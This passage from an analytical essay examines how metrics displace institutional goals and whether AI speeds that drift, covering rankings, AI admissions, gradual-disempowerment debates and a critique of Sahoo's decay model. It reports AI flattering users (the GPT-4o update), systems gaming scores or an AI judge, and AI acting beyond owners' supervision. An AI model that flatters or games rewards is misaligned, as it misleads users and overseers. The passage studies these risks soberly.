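These cases support the claim that competition puts those who refuse a metric at a disadvantage, but less strongly than the law school deans would have predicted. Reed kept its applicants through years of refusing, and Yale kept its rank after it refused. The harm seems to fall mainly on institutions that outsiders know only through the metric, and on people like the Utrecht biologist who need approval from places that still use it. A Chinese university that gave up SCI papers altogether would risk its place in a national funding programme, which is a heavier penalty than a lower position in a magazine ranking.

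Whether a metric can be reversed depends a good deal on who pays for it and who reads it. In Scotland, a single health service decided to end the payments, and recorded behaviour changed within a year. China's government had far more formal power over its universities than U.S. News has over American law schools, yet its orders achieved little at first, partly because one of the two ministries behind them was still rewarding performance on the indicators. Only U.S. News could abolish its law school ranking, and it had strong commercial reasons to continue.

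People need not value metrics for their own sake for the metrics to persist. In China and at the law schools, they survived mainly because someone still rewarded or read them. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that metrics permanently change what people want, since removing the reward may be enough to stop people pursuing them. But removing it seems difficult. The law schools got a better formula only when some of the most famous among them acted together, and even those schools could not get themselves removed from the rankings.

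## Whether the findings carry over to institutions run with AI

Law schools, hospitals and governments adapted to metrics that usually came out once a year and applied one formula to everyone. An AI system can judge a piece of work within seconds, comment on it in ordinary language and give each person different advice. Some of these differences should make a measure more likely to replace a goal and others less likely, so not all the evidence about rankings and targets applies to AI.

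### Reasons to expect more drift

Fast feedback helps people learn what raises a score, but it also helps whoever is responsible for the score correct it. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while law schools waited decades for a better formula. Fast feedback should therefore do the most harm where people adapt to a score faster than anyone revises it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem for public institutions, because democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades to work.

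Personal advice, a different kind of feedback, can reduce people's power without changing what they want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this mathematically. It compares what a person could achieve with no AI adviser to what she can expect after dealing with one, judging both by her original goals. Under one of the model's assumptions, the results she can secure by her own choices get worse as she becomes more compliant, even if her goals stay the same. The baseline is always what she could originally achieve unaided, although in reality she would also lose skills through disuse. Most studies of metrics looked for changes in behaviour or goals, so they would miss this loss.

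AI also makes it affordable to score things that institutions didn't score before. If grading costs as little as it did with ChatGPT in Almog and colleagues' caption experiment, a school could grade every lesson, and a hospital every conversation with a patient. In college admissions, though, AI has mostly made an existing evaluation cheaper, since colleges were reading essays long before they used AI. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reports that admissions offices across the United States are turning to AI to read essays and review transcripts. The University of North Carolina uses it to produce "data points" about both, according to Fortune (2025), though trained people still evaluate every application. Several colleges told Virginia Tech, which had adopted an AI essay reader, that they were interested but feared a backlash.

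AI may also increase drift by replacing professionals who ignore a metric when it doesn't fit the case. But *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) concludes that in city government, AI reorganizes officials' discretion more than it removes it, and sometimes moves it where the public can't see it. In one study it cites, caseworkers who had kept their jobs and some of their judgement said that predictive scores still encouraged them to attend to "easier" clients.

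Discretion does not always protect people, either. Heart surgeons used theirs to avoid very sick patients, and some Chicago teachers used theirs to alter answer sheets. Software is not at risk of being fired, but it may learn to game the score in the same ways if its designers reward it for the score. Replacing professionals should increase drift mainly where they had been using their discretion to resist the metric, as the editors in New York did when they kept their writers from becoming preoccupied with traffic figures. A direct test would follow one institution before and after software replaced such people, but that evidence is missing.

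### Reasons to expect less drift

Institutions use crude numbers partly because reading takes a lot of staff time. Virginia Tech received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, 10.2% more than the year before, according to its *FAQs* (2025). Software that reads well could let such a university rely less on test scores. The University of Colorado Boulder describes a study in which researchers trained language models to find signs of personal qualities, such as a willingness to help others, in application essays. On new essays, the models' ratings mostly matched those of human readers and seemed to credit these qualities evenly across demographic groups. A law school whose mission is to admit applicants whom other schools reject might have fared better if it had been judged by software that could read about that mission than by the U.S. News formula.

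In practice, though, an AI's reading may still be reduced to a number. At Virginia Tech (2025), a person and an AI each score an essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. People make all the admissions decisions. This is a sensible check on accuracy, but it uses a system that can process a whole essay only to confirm a score. Porter thought distant officials liked numbers because they are easy to compare and pass on, and numbers keep that advantage when an AI does the reading. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommender system, then daily active users for the company, and then quarterly revenue for the market. An AI that understands the user perfectly will not help much if everyone further along that chain still asks for the revenue figure.

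Their remedy is thick models of value, which are structured records of what people care about and why. These records should let a system distinguish a lasting value from a passing preference or an addiction. For example, an assistant might establish that someone asking about health wants vitality and joy, and has no interest in living as long as possible. If institutions could share these records as easily as they share numbers, metrics would lose one of their main advantages. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. The experiments with biased writing assistants also suggest a danger, since software that helps people put their views into words can change those views.

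*Culture in the Code* (2026) adds that even values formalized without distortion may be the wrong ones. The price of a tree's timber is a good measure for a timber company, but it leaves out the air the tree filters, the animals that live in it and the nutrients it returns to the soil. AI might estimate all of these, but someone would still have to decide that they matter.

AI may also help to detect gaming. Jacob and Levitt caught cheating teachers with statistics alone, and a language model could also look for suspicious patterns in text. But people and machines can learn to produce whatever an AI judge rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes attempts to improve a language model that judged changes proposed by self-improving AI agents. In rounds two to five of a six-round trial, rewriting the content of the judge's instructions brought no improvement. The only gain came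 from fixing the order in which the judge had to produce its output. The paper concludes that a reward tends to displace the true objective when the optimizer can learn the reward and satisfy it more easily than the objective. It recommends treating the AI's verdict as one input and basing the final decision on fixed checks that can't be swayed by persuasion.

For a complaints office, such a check might be whether each complaint received a reply within ten days. AI was supposed to make crude rules like this unnecessary. A check that can only reject bad work is less tempting to maximize than a ranking, but teachers in Chicago seem to have adapted to a pass mark too.

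### Critics of gradual disempowerment and the replies

Some critics doubt that society would let these changes continue unopposed. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main driver of events and the public as onlookers. The feedback loops that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe only make matters worse. Jedlička expects people to interpret AI, organize around it and fight over it, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811–1812. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, which may help them organize, and American screenwriters have already won rules on AI through strikes and collective bargaining. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, because their institutions differ too much for one smooth global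 decline.

The record on metrics partly supports Jedlička. Users' complaints helped to reverse the GPT-4o update, and the law schools' boycott changed the ranking formula. But the schools are still in the ranking, and Jedlička notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. His list of neglected mechanisms also includes lock-in, where sunk costs and the need to coordinate make a choice hard to reverse, which supports the opposing view. He doesn't specify when resistance would win, and he concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

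David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, does not expect people to be passive. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he predicted that citizens living on a universal basic income would become something like "full-time activists", because lobbying for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead. He said governments would then restrict protest, since they would no longer need those citizens to move about freely and go to work. His prediction addresses the charge of passivity, but it assumes that the state could suppress millions of people with free time, which Jedlička thinks the defenders take too much for granted.

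A second group of critics asks who would lose power, and how. In the forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson points out that if humans own the capital, the income from AI goes to humans. The heads of a few states and AI companies, he argues, could ask truthful AI systems where their rivalry was leading, and are few enough to strike a deal. In his view, the convincing versions of the argument either involve misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in charge. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those.

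Kulveit replied in the comments that culture shapes what owners want. He wrote that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with hardly any money influence what Elon Musk thinks, so being rich does not protect a person's preferences. People can also keep formal control after losing real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that kings lost their powers through revolts and executions, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power. Davidson answered that humans would still own the AI systems that produce the culture.

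In the law schools, the deans' formal power did not protect them, as Kulveit would expect, but the influence they lost went to other people, as Davidson would expect.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that version, companies sell flattering AI because customers reward it in the short term. People who profit from handing over decisions adopt beliefs that justify doing so, and truthful AI becomes unpopular because it makes everyone involved look bad. This version is the closest to the research on metrics, since the companies are in effect pursuing approval ratings. The thumbs-up data from Claude conversations make its first step plausible. Davidson still doubted that markets would drive out truthful AI altogether, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it.

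The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the premise that owning an AI means controlling it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that owners who insist on supervising their systems will lose to owners who let theirs act alone. How quickly they lose would depend on the field, as it did for institutions that refused to be ranked. Reed College, for example, refused and kept its applicants. Duvenaud offers as a precedent the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly failed to share in the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. However, he admitted to Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not keep collecting a small share forever.

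Even researchers sympathetic to the concept of gradual disempowerment find it too loosely defined. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework, and suggests that studies following institutions over time might then detect disempowerment early. Duvenaud's interview mentions plans for an index of how much agency people are losing. Such an index would be useful, but a government with a bad score would have the usual incentive to improve the score without giving people more agency.

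### A model in which lost capacity never returns

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers a formal model of governments that use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work. In the model, these systems draw attention to vivid crises, so governments neglect slow risks and hand more decisions to AI. Officials then lose the expertise they would need to take the decisions back. According to Sahoo, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, and ordinary safeguards only delay it.

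The main equation gives an institution's capacity for human decision-making, C, from one year to the next:

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI. If an agency delegates half its decisions but its officials stay in practice, its capacity falls by 4% a year and halves in about 17 years. If it delegates everything and its officials fall out of practice, its capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in less than four years.

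No term in this equation can make capacity rise, so in the model officials can't retrain and the agency can't hire. As long as the agency delegates a fixed share of its decisions, however small, its capacity shrinks towards zero. Sahoo tried slower and faster rates of decay and found a point of no return in every case, after anywhere from 8 to 50 years. Sahoo took this as a sign of robustness, but every case used the same equation, so changing the rate could only change when that point was reached.

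If training and recruitment restored 5% of the missing capacity each year (an invented figure), the agency that delegates half its decisions would settle at about 56% of its original capacity, and the one that delegates everything at about 23%. Those are serious losses, but either agency could recover by delegating less. Whether disempowerment is irreversible therefore depends on how fast institutions can rebuild expertise, a rate the model sets to zero.

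Sahoo's reason is that rebuilding expertise would compete for money with AI systems that look more efficient, so institutions would not pay for it. The evidence is US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning, which fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and never recovered from the financial crisis. The figures show a lasting cut, but not that expertise fell as much as spending or that Congress could not have restored it, and AI had little to do with federal budgeting for most of the period. Sahoo acknowledges that one country is not enough and that the decay rates are uncertain. One of the paper's proposals, protected budgets for prevention, would amount to adding the missing term.

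### A conditional version of the threat

A narrower claim requires a definition of control that allows for partial losses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and change them later. One group can lose control while another keeps it, and people can lose some control without AI gaining any. By this definition, a law school that can't stop pursuing its rank without seriously harming itself has already lost some control over its goals.

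The evidence on metrics suggests that AI is most likely to pull an institution's goals towards a measure under five conditions.

1. One measure dominates the field. Business schools have several rankings and kept more control over their reputations than law schools did. AI could create a dominant measure that nobody publishes, if most employers judged applicants with the same few models. It could also weaken existing rankings by helping each applicant compare schools on her own priorities.
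2. Outsiders act on the measure when they decide where to study, whom to hire or what to fund. An AI assistant that chooses a school or a supplier on someone's behalf would have the same effect.
3. Professionals have little discretion to set the measure aside. This condition seems to matter less when outsiders respond strongly, since deans controlled their scholarship budgets and still gave way.
4. Newcomers learn the job under the measure and have no earlier practice to compare it with. Sauder saw signs of this among associate deans.
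5. Nobody can leave at a price they can afford. Amazon closed its token leaderboard and saved money, whereas a Chinese university that gave up indexed papers would have risked its funding.

None of the AI cases so far clearly meets all five conditions. The conditions also concern whether goals drift, not whether the drift does harm. England's four-hour target met several of them and still saved lives. Drift can do harm only if there is an easier way to raise the measure than doing the work.

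This version covers only part of the original argument, since citizens could also lose their influence over an automated government that no single metric dominated. But where the two versions overlap, they lead to different predictions, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Original argument | Conditional version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A benefits agency automates most of its work, and several bodies judge it by conflicting measures | Drift becomes more likely, because the agency depends less on people | Little drift towards any one measure |
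| A university keeps all its staff, but a single AI-generated score steers applicants and funding | Dependence on human staff holds drift back | Drift anyway, starting with budgets and hiring |
| A company ranks its staff with an AI score that no customer sees | Competition may keep the score in use | Gaming, until the company notices the cost and drops the score |
| A clinic uses AI to write up its notes, and nobody scores them | Growing dependence may reduce people's influence | No goal drift, though staff may lose skills |

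The university and the benefits agency would be the most informative, because the two versions differ on whether human staff provide much protection in those cases. If automated agencies with several conflicting measures drifted as far as fully staffed ones with a single score, the conditional version would be wrong about what causes the change.

It also predicts that AI will greatly speed up changes in behaviour, since people can see within days what a score rewards. But if personal goals change mainly through staff turnover, they should change no faster than before, because replacing staff still takes years. Suppose a group of hospitals drops an AI score after ten years, with no other reward attached to it. Doctors who trained before the score existed should return to their old priorities sooner than doctors who trained under it. If both groups changed back equally fast, training under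 a measure would matter less than the conditional version assumes. If the older doctors held on to the score as firmly as the younger ones, it would have changed people mid-career, which few of the studies of metrics have found.

Many institutions plan to keep a person in charge of the final decision. If the conditional version is right, this will do little when that person's own career depends on the same score. An admissions office could test this by showing all its officers the AI's essay scores, then judging some officers by the average score of the class they admit and others only by how their students do later.
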